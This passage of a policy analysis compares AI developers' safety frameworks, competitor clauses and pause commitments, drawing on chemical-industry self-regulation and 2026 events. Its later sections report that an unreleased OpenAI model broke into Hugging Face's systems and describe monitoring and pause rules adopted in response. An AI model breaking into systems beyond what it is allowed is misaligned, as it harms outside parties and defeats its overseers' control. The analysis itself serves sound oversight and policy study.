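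Restricting access soon became less distinctive. Later that month, CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice about an article in TIME, described leading companies as increasingly restricting access to their most capable models. That would be good news if they had all become more careful, but customers could no longer identify the careful company by its restrictions.

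Publishing a safety framework set Anthropic apart at first, but newcomers could then adapt an existing text. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends looking beyond a signal's literal meaning to how a community uses it. By that standard, observers can now learn little about a company from the fact that it has a framework, so they have to look for clauses that a careless company would be reluctant to copy.

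### What happened in older industries

The chemical industry's experience was a long test of whether promises without penalties separate careful companies from careless ones. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Its main U.S. trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program of ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Nash studied the environmental codes of U.S. trade associations and found that they had emerged in industries that the public and government considered unsafe or untrustworthy.

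Responsible Care resembled the AI frameworks in some ways. It required companies to have certain procedures but let them choose their own targets. They graded their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check it. The association never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using reports on 3,606 facilities at about 1,500 companies. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for a facility of its size and line of business. Members had higher emissions than their peers. Larger and better-known companies were also more likely to belong, which the signaling view would predict because they had more reputation to protect.

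In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than nonmembers. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but few companies joined or left during the period, so this test had little statistical power. The safest conclusion is that members improved no faster. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and the improvement sped up after 1990 mainly among companies outside the program.

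King and Lenox suggest that a common standard can act as a "smoke screen". Without one, companies would respond to public pressure in slightly different ways, and outsiders could use those differences to tell which were serious. Once they all adopt the same program, the poor performers look like everyone else. If this applies to AI, the differences between frameworks may be useful even if companies wrote the frameworks for show, because what a company is willing to promise reveals something about it.

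The comparison has limits. The trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership, so many dirtier companies joined because they already belonged to the association, not to send a signal. King and Lenox also note that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The program also changed. A defender said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the industry had modernized its management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programs tend to combine outside pressure with impartial checks.

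The evidence on ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a facility's environmental effects, is more encouraging. Setting up a management system and having it audited cost roughly $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, and facilities had to recertify every year. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied 3,709 U.S. facilities, 151 of them certified. They estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent violating clean air rules by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

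Most of this estimated effect comes from a statistical adjustment. Before the adjustment, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time on average and uncertified ones 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. Potoski and Prakash adjusted for the kinds of facilities that seek certification, including their past violations and how often inspectors visited. This is reasonable, because a facility in trouble with regulators may have more reason to join. Their result doesn't contradict King and Lenox's, because they measured compliance with the law, while King and Lenox measured pollution. In a later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski found that ISO 14001 members also pollute less on average.

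Potoski and Prakash interviewed nine regulators, all of whom recognized ISO 14001 as a sign of some commitment. Only one of the three plant managers they interviewed described it as a signal to consumers. Facilities were also more likely to join if their neighbors were better educated, perhaps because such neighbors can better understand what a certificate means. If AI is similar, the main audiences for safety frameworks will be regulators and the security teams of large customers, and companies will have less reason to be strict about anything those audiences can't check.

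The nuclear power industry may be the best model for AI developers. King and Lenox cite earlier research that credits the industry's self-regulatory body with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. But the industry had few companies, they faced less economic competition, and a government regulator was ready to step in. Frontier AI also has few companies, but so far it lacks the weaker competition and the regulator.

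### Promises that keep a law away

Companies can also benefit from voluntary restraint if it keeps legislators from regulating them. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models how this can happen. Citizens who want a law have to organize and lobby for it, which is expensive. If an industry improves enough on its own, a law is no longer worth the expense to them. The paper's evidence on toxic chemicals fits the model, since companies reduced their releases more where conservation groups had more members and the threat of regulation was therefore greater.

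Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett didn't think this was necessarily bad. Under some conditions everyone gains, because companies avoid a stricter law and citizens get a cleaner environment without paying for a political campaign. A safety framework could have the same effect. But citizens can measure toxic releases much more easily than the chance that an AI system will help someone build a weapon, so an AI company might satisfy them with a smaller improvement, or with a document that only looks like an improvement.

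Forestalling legislation can't be AI companies' only motive, because the leading ones have been asking for regulation. Critics explain those requests differently.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI stand to gain

In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly warned about the dangers of AI. Soon afterward, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI progress to slow down. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists the steps Amodei proposed. Companies would bring in outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would try to extend the arrangement to authoritarian countries.

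ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, said the companies stood to gain political influence before the midterm elections and money from their expected stock market listings. Experts and former government evaluators told the reporter that the companies seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms for their own safety rules. According to the story, the companies used Coxon's resignation to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital.

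Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that the companies are more comfortable talking about future threats than about surveillance, hacking incidents or AI in warfare. Her point is similar to Khlaaf's complaint, and it is a reason to look at which risks a framework covers as well as how strict it is. A company could write strict rules about dangers that may never arise and none about harms its customers already complain about. But a framework devoted to catastrophic risks isn't insincere just because it leaves other problems to other policies.

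Anthropic answered the charge by saying that it had been calling for regulation for several years. This makes it unlikely that the company invented its position for a stock market listing, though it could still benefit from the position now. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The pause is better evidence than a statement because the company gave something up by pausing. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that OpenAI was putting off its listing for the year while it continued its safety efforts. Waiting to raise money is also a sacrifice, unless the company had other reasons to wait.

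Another problem for the simplest version of the charge is that companies that only wanted to please the people in power would have chosen a different message. President Trump called talk of AI's dangers to humanity a hoax designed to help China, and his administration showed little interest in new regulation. The companies might have been appealing to voters, or to whoever wins the next election, but that is riskier than ordinary marketing.

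The most serious commercial charge is that safety rules protect large companies from smaller competitors. Suppose a testing requirement costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of a large company's $50 billion revenue, but 20% of a startup's $100 million. The large company could sincerely support the requirement for safety reasons and still welcome the burden on the startup. It would gain even more if lawmakers copied its own framework, because it would already have the staff and procedures to comply.

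The strength of this charge depends on the rule. California's law on frameworks, for example, does not apply to most startups. An agreement among the leading companies to limit how fast they develop AI is more worrying, since competition law is partly meant to prevent such deals between rivals. OpenAI representatives said they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to work on safety. A joint slowdown could reduce the risk of a disaster and also benefit the leading companies.

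Lobbying may be more revealing than public statements. In June 2026, an executive order asked AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for 30 days of safety testing before general release. The period was originally 90 days, but the administration reportedly shortened it after lobbying, according to Chatham House. If a company that publicly praised outside testing also lobbied for the shorter period, that would be strong evidence that it wanted the reputation more than the tests. Lobbying for the full 90 days would be evidence of the opposite.

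### Self-interest can pay for real safeguards

A company can profit from a promise and still intend to keep it. In Spence's model, the workers who signal high productivity are in fact more productive, and they also want the higher wage. Potoski and Prakash explain voluntary programs by a similar mix of motives. Some companies would accept the cost of polluting less if people gave them credit for it, and some people would like to give that credit but can't tell which companies deserve it. A believable signal shows them which companies do, so there is less pollution than there would have been otherwise.

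AI safeguards could work the same way. Engineers who build filters against biological weapons need salaries and computing power, and a safety team will get both more easily if the sales department thinks the filters will win contracts. Karnofsky's account of how Anthropic's public policy got several departments to cooperate on such filters fits this explanation as well as it fits a purely principled one, and the filters block the same requests under either explanation.

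Companies also have a selfish reason to care about their rivals' safety. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that a whole industry often suffers when its members fail to regulate themselves. The Bhopal disaster damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. If one AI developer caused a disaster, the public would probably blame the others too, so a careful developer might sincerely want everyone to adopt its rules and also expect to profit if they did.

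A company that builds filters because customers like them may stop maintaining them if customers lose interest, or may spend its money on the safeguards that are easiest to show off. Potoski and Prakash warn that audiences sometimes fail to reward companies even when those companies do what they promised. Self-interest is therefore a decent reason to expect safeguards that important customers want and can check, but a weaker reason to expect protection for people who aren't customers, who would make up most of the victims of a catastrophe.

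### Evidence against the signaling view

Proponents of the signaling view can use it to explain almost anything. For example, they can call a strict promise a signal to recruits and its withdrawal a signal to investors. To be worth testing, the view has to predict which clauses companies will write for an audience.

The signaling view predicts that frameworks will differ most in the parts that outsiders notice, such as pause commitments and prominent governance bodies. Differences in obscure technical clauses count against it. For example, few customers or senators would have rewarded Anthropic for testing its models less often, so the company's explanation for that change is more plausible. The signaling view would also be weaker if companies with very different customers and investors kept writing similar clauses, or if the timing of their revisions was unrelated to elections, funding rounds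 or public scandals.

Expensive precautions that a company never publicized would be stronger evidence. If an auditor or a former employee revealed that a developer had delayed a model for months over safety concerns and told nobody outside, it would be hard to argue that the developer did it for publicity. It would also be hard to explain a restriction as mere advertising if the company kept it after its most valuable audience turned against it. The June directive created a test of this kind, since any developer that still limits how the government uses its models now risks losing federal contracts. Keeping the limits might please other customers, but the less a company gains by keeping them, the more likely it is that someone there thinks they are right.

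## The case that competition pulls the frameworks toward the weakest terms

A company can sincerely want strong safeguards and still weaken them because it fears losing to a rival that has none. If this fear shapes the frameworks, they should become more alike as the stricter companies move toward the laxest. People usually call this a race to the bottom.

### Why one company's loosening can spread

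Safeguards take computing power, staff and time. In response to Astra, for example, OpenAI paid for the monitoring, suspended one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold while it tested smaller ones. A rival that skipped all this could have spent those weeks training and used the computing power to serve customers.

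Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers compete for customers who will spend 100 in total, and that safeguards cost each developer 10. If both keep their safeguards, they split the customers and earn 40 each. If only one drops them, it releases its models sooner and wins 65 of the 100. Each developer that drops its safeguards also makes an industry-wide scandal more likely, which costs both developers an average of 15 each. The table shows what one developer earns.

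| | Rival keeps safeguards | Rival drops safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps safeguards | 40 | 10 |
| Company drops safeguards | 50 | 20 |

Each company earns 10 more by dropping its safeguards, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop them and earn 20 each, although they would have earned 40 each if both had kept them. This can happen even if neither company is reckless, and a rule against dropping safeguards would leave both better off. These figures don't include the harm to people outside the industry, who would suffer most in a disaster.

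A company that has publicly promised to keep its safeguards may be stuck earning 10 while its rival earns 50. A competitor clause lets it loosen its safeguards when the rival does, without breaking its word. But one company's decision to loosen its safeguards can then affect every company with such a clause, including those that would otherwise have accepted the loss and kept their safeguards.

In theory, competitor clauses could also have the opposite effect. If the rival knows that the company will follow it in dropping safeguards, it can expect to end up with 20, so it does better to keep its safeguards and earn 40. This works only if companies can see each other's safeguards and respond quickly, which is hard when they keep many of their precautions secret.

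The leading developers believe the competitive pressure is real. Anthropic cited it when it dropped its unconditional pause commitment. OpenAI has also argued that a lab holding back on its own can fall behind competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Both companies have an interest in believing this, since it excuses them from holding back first.

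### How the clauses changed

The idea of an exception for companies facing reckless rivals is as old as the frameworks. In its 2023 proposal, METR raised the concern that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It suggested that a company might continue development if the risk from others was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

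*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, traced what companies did with this idea. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI would itself help with the defense. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities.

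In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception considerably. It said it might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor, and the catastrophe did not have to be imminent. Anthropic reasoned that lowering its requirements would add only a little to the danger. Instead of consulting governments first, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the U.S. government to regulate.

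Google DeepMind used the loosest wording, in February 2025. It wrote that its decision to adopt the protocols in its framework might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. The sentence included no test for deciding this and no minimum that Google DeepMind would keep to regardless.

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its second framework, in April 2025. The clause said OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a rival developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It also had to judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement, emphasized stronger requirements for minimizing risk, but Fortune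 (2025) reported the next day that critics had noticed the competitor clause.

Three leading developers had therefore added or widened a competitor clause within six months. This pattern is consistent with a race to the bottom, but also with three policy teams reading each other's frameworks and noticing a useful exception. The clauses also didn't get steadily weaker, since OpenAI's had more conditions than Anthropic's. In September 2025, Google removed its sentence about other organizations' protocols. It may only have been responding to criticism, in which case public criticism had more influence than competition, at least on the wording.

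### What the current versions allow

All three companies still take their rivals into account, though in different ways.

| Developer | What rivals' weaker safeguards can affect | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The argument for going ahead when industry-wide risk is high | Explain the comparison in a Risk Report, and get approval from its board and Trust if the comparison plays a major role |
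| OpenAI | The safeguards it requires in one area of risk | Meet the conditions of its 2025 clause, including a public announcement |
| Google DeepMind | Whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, and whether security is adequate | Follow its usual internal review |

Anthropic replaced its 2024 exception with a procedure. It applies when Anthropic thinks AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals would create much of that risk anyway. Anthropic must then say how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', and describe any benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Trust must also approve the argument, which is a real hurdle because normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve a Risk Report.

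OpenAI has a second, less noticeable way to take rivals into account. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. The conditions in the competitor clause don't apply to this step. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence a release without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

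Google deleted one sentence, but its framework still takes other developers' models and safeguards into account. When a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google considers whether similar models with few safeguards are already available, because its own release would then probably add little risk. For models that could speed up AI research, it doesn't list rivals' models among the factors for judging deployment safeguards. It can still treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models.

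These differences affect whether outsiders would know that a company had relied on a rival's conduct. OpenAI would have to announce that it was using its clause, and Anthropic would have to explain its reasoning in a published report. Google could take a rival's weak safeguards into account in an ordinary release decision, and outsiders might never find out. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones set the pace, had not yet arisen. OpenAI's public response to Astra was to add safeguards.

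### Three hard judgments

Competitor clauses depend on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. Measuring this is often sensible, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to reliably estimate a model's total risk, but testers can often tell whether it makes a dangerous task easier than before. It becomes a problem when the baseline is whatever a rival has just released. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had more fatal crashes.

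They found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with frameworks in October 2025 referred to risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of these references are faint. Microsoft compares its models with currently available tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon mentions only publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search, which may or may not include rivals' models. Neither passage amounts to a plan to weaken safeguards if competitors do.

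A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario wouldn't happen without that particular model. If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, each could argue that its own wasn't essential, and under this definition neither model would be critical. Meta hasn't made clear how it applies the definition.

To lower its safeguards without increasing the total risk, a company has to get three things right. First, it has to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own. Capability is difficult to judge even with full access to a model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in 2025, it was still working out whether its own model had passed the threshold that required them. A company judging a rival's model may have to rely on the rival's publications, which can exaggerate performance or use tests that aren't comparable.

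The developer also has to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some safeguards secret for security or commercial reasons, and an outsider who tests a model may not notice, for example, that its developer removed dangerous material from the training data. Companies also lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to measure a rival's any better.

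Finally, the company has to work out how loosening its safeguards would change the total risk. Suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon and a poorly protected model already exists. A second one adds no risk only if the terrorist knows about the first, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. The argument that a second model adds no risk is even weaker for accidents such as bad medical advice, since the harm grows with the number of people using poorly protected models. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

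Mistakes in the first two judgments can easily favor loosening, because a company that overrates a rival's model or underrates the rival's safeguards will wrongly conclude that it can relax its own requirements. The company also has a commercial reason to make both mistakes. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts rigorously helps, because OpenAI can't use the clause if it can't find out what a rival has done.

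The reasoning itself also has a problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill even if that mine had been safe, but courts in some places would hold all five owners liable. Five AI companies could make the same excuse, and each could be right about its own contribution while together they cause a disaster.

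### How small increases add up

A race to the bottom can happen in small steps. Suppose five companies take turns deciding how much risk to accept, and each accepts 5% more than the one before. If the starting level is 100, the first company accepts 105, the second about 110, and the fifth about 128. The accepted risk has risen by 28% in one round, although no company raised it by more than 5%. After three rounds it has reached about 208, more than double the starting level.

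A fixed baseline would prevent this. If no company could accept more than 5% above the original 100, the first could go to 105 and the rest could go no higher. Some frameworks already have fixed baselines. Anthropic defines one of its biological weapons thresholds by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and Google compares its misuse thresholds with a world without generative AI. A rival's new release can't change either comparison. But both companies can still consider current rivals when deciding what to do about a model that has crossed a threshold.

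OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would also stop this slide if every company made and kept it. A company could then loosen its terms only if a rival's were laxer, so the laxest company could not loosen its own. No company could end up with weaker terms than the laxest one already had.

The promise still leaves a lot of room, because the limit it sets depends on the least careful developer, which might have no framework at all. Suppose a company accepts a risk of 10 and its laxest rival accepts 50. The company could go up to 49, almost five times its old level, and remain more protective than the rival. If the rival then moved to 100, the limit would rise to 99. OpenAI's separate condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent such jumps, but it depends on the hardest of the judgments described above.

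### Competition can also raise standards

Dropping safeguards might lose a developer customers, whereas the example with two developers assumed it would win them. If the company that dropped its safeguards ended up with 40 of the 100, it would earn only 25 after the cost of a possible scandal, so it would do better to keep the safeguards and earn 40. It needs to win more than 55 to come out ahead, because dropping safeguards saves it 10 but costs it 15 in added risk. With these numbers, keeping safeguards is the better choice even if customers don't prefer the safer company, as long as they don't switch.

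*Trading Up* (1995), by the political scientist David Vogel, describes competition that raised standards, which Vogel called the California effect. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers built cleaner cars to sell there. Congress later brought the national limits up to California's. German carmakers, which already made cleaner cars for the American market, supported stricter rules in Europe, where some competitors were less prepared.

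Car exhaust was a favorable case, because an inspector could measure it and a company whose car failed the test couldn't sell it in a very large market. AI developers face nothing quite so clear. A large bank could refuse to buy from a developer with poor security, but it would need some way to check the developer's security. Vogel's cases also began with a government's rule, so they are better evidence that competition can spread a high standard than that it will create one.

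Comparing companies with each other doesn't have to lower standards either. European transport regulation includes a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Like the competitor clauses, this principle is relative, but it uses the best existing system as the baseline rather than the worst.

Anthropic has tried to write something similar into Appendix A of its current policy, which contains three commitments about competitors. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as needed until it has that argument or loses its lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions,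 delaying if necessary. Third, if one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

The first two commitments apply at opposite extremes, and Anthropic could easily fall between them. If some of its close rivals were careful but one was careless or secretive, Anthropic would have no clear lead and couldn't show that all its competitors had strong safeguards, so neither commitment would require a delay. This gap matters more now because Anthropic has already met the threshold that "highly capable" refers to, which is for AI that speeds up AI research.

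If OpenAI can't tell what its rivals are doing, it has to keep its safeguards as they are, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay don't take effect under the same uncertainty. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether those promises apply. It would still have to follow the plans it has made for itself regardless of what competitors do, and it has said it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. But a competitor can prevent Appendix A from raising standards by publishing nothing.

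The copying commitment is more likely to make a difference, since Anthropic needs evidence about only one competitor. It could quickly spread a cheap, effective filter through the industry, but it does much less to spread expensive safeguards, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

### Telling good convergence from bad

If the frameworks become more alike, that alone won't show which way competition is pulling them, because companies might be copying the best practice they can find or settling on the least they can get away with. A looser rule can also be good practice. If every developer followed Anthropic in testing its models less often, and the tests became more thorough as a result, the frameworks would look weaker on paper even though the companies were testing better.

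If competition is driving standards down, companies should loosen their frameworks soon after a rival does, mostly in the same areas. What happened in 2026 doesn't fit this very well. Less than two months after Anthropic rewrote its policy, Google raised the security level it recommends for models that reach its misuse thresholds. The new level includes simulated attacks by well-resourced hackers and measures against insiders. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the update an improvement overall. However, Google kept the option of accepting weaker security if it matched that of similar models, so its actual security could be below the level it recommends.

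A company will copy a cheap safeguard whether it is racing to the top or the bottom, so only the spread of expensive safeguards is much evidence of which race is under way. Observers should also look at the reasons a company gives for dropping a safeguard. Test results showing that the safeguard did little would suggest that the company had learned something, whereas competition is the better explanation if the company's only argument is that a rival has dropped the same safeguard.

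The best test would be a rival releasing a model with Astra's hacking abilities and clearly weaker protection. OpenAI would then have a commercial reason to cut back its monitoring and a clause that might allow it. If OpenAI kept paying for the monitoring and its rival later added something similar, that would be good evidence of a race to the top. If OpenAI cut the monitoring and other developers then cited that decision to justify their own cuts, the fear of a race to the bottom would have proved correct.

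## What happened when pause commitments became costly

Developers give up little by promising to pause while the models the promise covers are years away. In 2026 those models arrived, or came close enough that developers had to decide what their promises meant. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February. OpenAI suspended some of its training and restricted work on Astra in the summer. In November Anthropic delayed its next model, even though it no longer had a general commitment to pause.

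The four explanations predict different behavior when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage. If companies chose their rules as deliberate policy, they should mostly follow them even then, or change them openly and for reasons that don't depend on what they gain by the change. If the rules are signals, a company should keep its promise while that is easy, look for a way out shortly before it would have to pause, and publicize any pause it carries out. If competition is driving the changes, companies should cite their rivals when they drop a pause commitment, and the rivals should soon do the same. If nobody planned many of the clauses, a company should find that its rule doesn't quite fit the situation and have to improvise.

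A company can pause for several of these reasons at once. Knowing whether a written rule required the pause and what the company gave up helps distinguish them. When a company gives up something significant to follow a rule, that is evidence that the rule matters. If no rule required the pause, it is evidence about the company's current leaders, but weaker evidence about its framework.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise

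Anthropic ended its pause commitment on February 24, 2026. According to Anthropic's description in version 3.0, the earlier policy required the company to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Anthropic carries out its own plans whatever rivals do, and recommends stricter measures for the whole industry |
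| Risk that matters most | The risk from Anthropic's own models | The risk from all developers' models together |
| If safeguards fall short | Pause | Report the shortfall, with a promise to delay only in certain situations |
| Test for going ahead | Are the required safeguards in place? | Do the benefits justify the risks? |

Anthropic's old promise to pause was nearly unconditional, though people usually call it fully unconditional. It always had an exception for reckless rivals, and the company widened that exception in 2024. Without such a rival, the company's only way out of a pause was to finish its safeguards.

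The threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research shows what changed in practice. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even the most capable governments couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, which probably requires controls that even the developer's chief executive can't get around. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep complete records of its critical AI development work, systematically test its models' behavior, and publish reports with outside review.

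Anthropic could carry out its whole plan and still fall short of what it recommends. The new policy requires the company to tell the public about that gap, whereas the old one called for it to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's best-known reason for changing its pause commitment is the collective action problem. If a careful developer stops alone, careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 2024 exception already let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards.

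A second reason is that one company may not be able to build the strongest safeguards on its own. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND on protecting model weights. RAND's researchers describe a security level that would stop the most capable state hackers even in their top-priority operations. They consider this level "currently not possible" and think it will probably require help from national security agencies. An exception for reckless rivals doesn't solve this problem, because a company that had promised to reach such a level before continuing might have to stop indefinitely even if every developer were equally careful.

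The thresholds were also harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. It had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed one to persuade governments and other companies to act too, but its biology tests proved inconclusive. Anthropic took precautions with its own models in such cases, but the uncertainty weakened its case for asking others to do the same. Governments were also harder to persuade because they had turned their attention to competitiveness and economic growth.

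When most of the evidence about a model's safety is inconclusive, whether a company ever pauses depends largely on where its commitment places the burden of proof. If the company must pause unless it can show that the model is safe, it has to stop after an inconclusive test. It can continue after the same test if its commitment requires a pause only once someone has shown that the model is dangerous.

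An absolute promise also gives a company a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. If the declaration would halt its main business, everyone from the testers to the chief executive will be tempted to believe that the model falls just short or that the existing safeguards are good enough. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have kept its promise on paper by defining its higher levels of safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it decided that this would go against the spirit of the policy.

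These are good reasons to change the promise, but weaker reasons to change it as much as Anthropic did. It could have promised a pause of limited length, perhaps three months, during which it would publish its evidence and press governments and rivals to act. A single company could keep that promise, and the sacrifice would still be large enough to make it meaningful.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

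Critics thought Anthropic gave up its central promise as soon as keeping it looked likely to hurt the company. Khlaaf's complaint about a veneer of safety was one version of this charge. Six months later, the contrast with OpenAI made Anthropic's position more awkward. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that Anthropic had rolled back its own commitment to pause.

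Karnofsky replies that a long voluntary pause was never one of the policies' main goals, and that public targets do more good when a company can realistically meet them. This is useful evidence of what the designers wanted, but customers, employees and lawmakers could rely only on the text. GovAI's analysis of the rewrite also describes the original policy as containing a promise to pause. And when Anthropic made other parts of the policy more flexible in October 2024, it said in the changelog that it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky's argument explains why the company might have been wise to drop the promise, but it doesn't show that the public was wrong to think Anthropic had made one.

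Anthropic withdrew the promise rather than breaking it. It published the change and its reasons, and it acted before its models reached the higher levels. The difference may be small for anyone who was relying on the promise, because they lost its protection as the risk it covered was getting closer.

The episode fits the competition explanation best, because Anthropic cited its rivals as a reason. The detailed argument about infeasible safeguards also fits a deliberate choice. The timing is what we would expect under the signaling view, since Anthropic announced only nine months later that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Nobody can say whether the old policy would have forced a pause at that point, because Anthropic had left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined.

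The loss of trust also did Anthropic little visible financial harm. The company made its stock market debut on November 19 after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Some investors may have preferred the company without the promise. If so, the penalty meant to make developers keep such promises was weakest among the people with the most money at stake.

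### OpenAI stops some of its training

OpenAI kept its pause rule after Anthropic dropped its own. If competition were the main force, OpenAI should have dropped its rule soon after. In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide how to apply the rule, but by then it had already begun a separate pause for a different reason.

That pause came after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

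For two weeks, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards successful attempts. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on August 18.

The Preparedness Framework didn't clearly require any of this. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, the framework commits it to checking the information and reviewing the safeguards, but not to suspending training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was already rewriting the framework.

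OpenAI said the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no total. But a company whose model has just broken into someone else's computers has ordinary reasons to stop and fix the problem. The victim might sue, customers might leave, and the next break-in might be worse. A company that cared nothing about catastrophic risk could have made the same decision, so this pause is weak evidence for any view about why frameworks differ.

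The changes that followed did include a precise pause rule, on a much smaller scale. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Anthropic had found that burden of proof very hard to meet for a whole generation of models, but it is practical here because stopping one run for a few hours disrupts comparatively little.

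### What the rule required for Astra

OpenAI restricted work on Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, because of what it might be able to do. That makes this case the better test of a written rule. OpenAI announced the restrictions on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical capability.

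For a model at that level, the framework requires safeguards during development and also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard when it published the framework in April 2025, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, pointed out. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

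OpenAI announced stricter controls, including isolated testing environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the model weights. It then paused only the Astra work that didn't yet meet them. On August 18, a significant number of jobs were still on hold, but some Astra training and testing met the new requirements.

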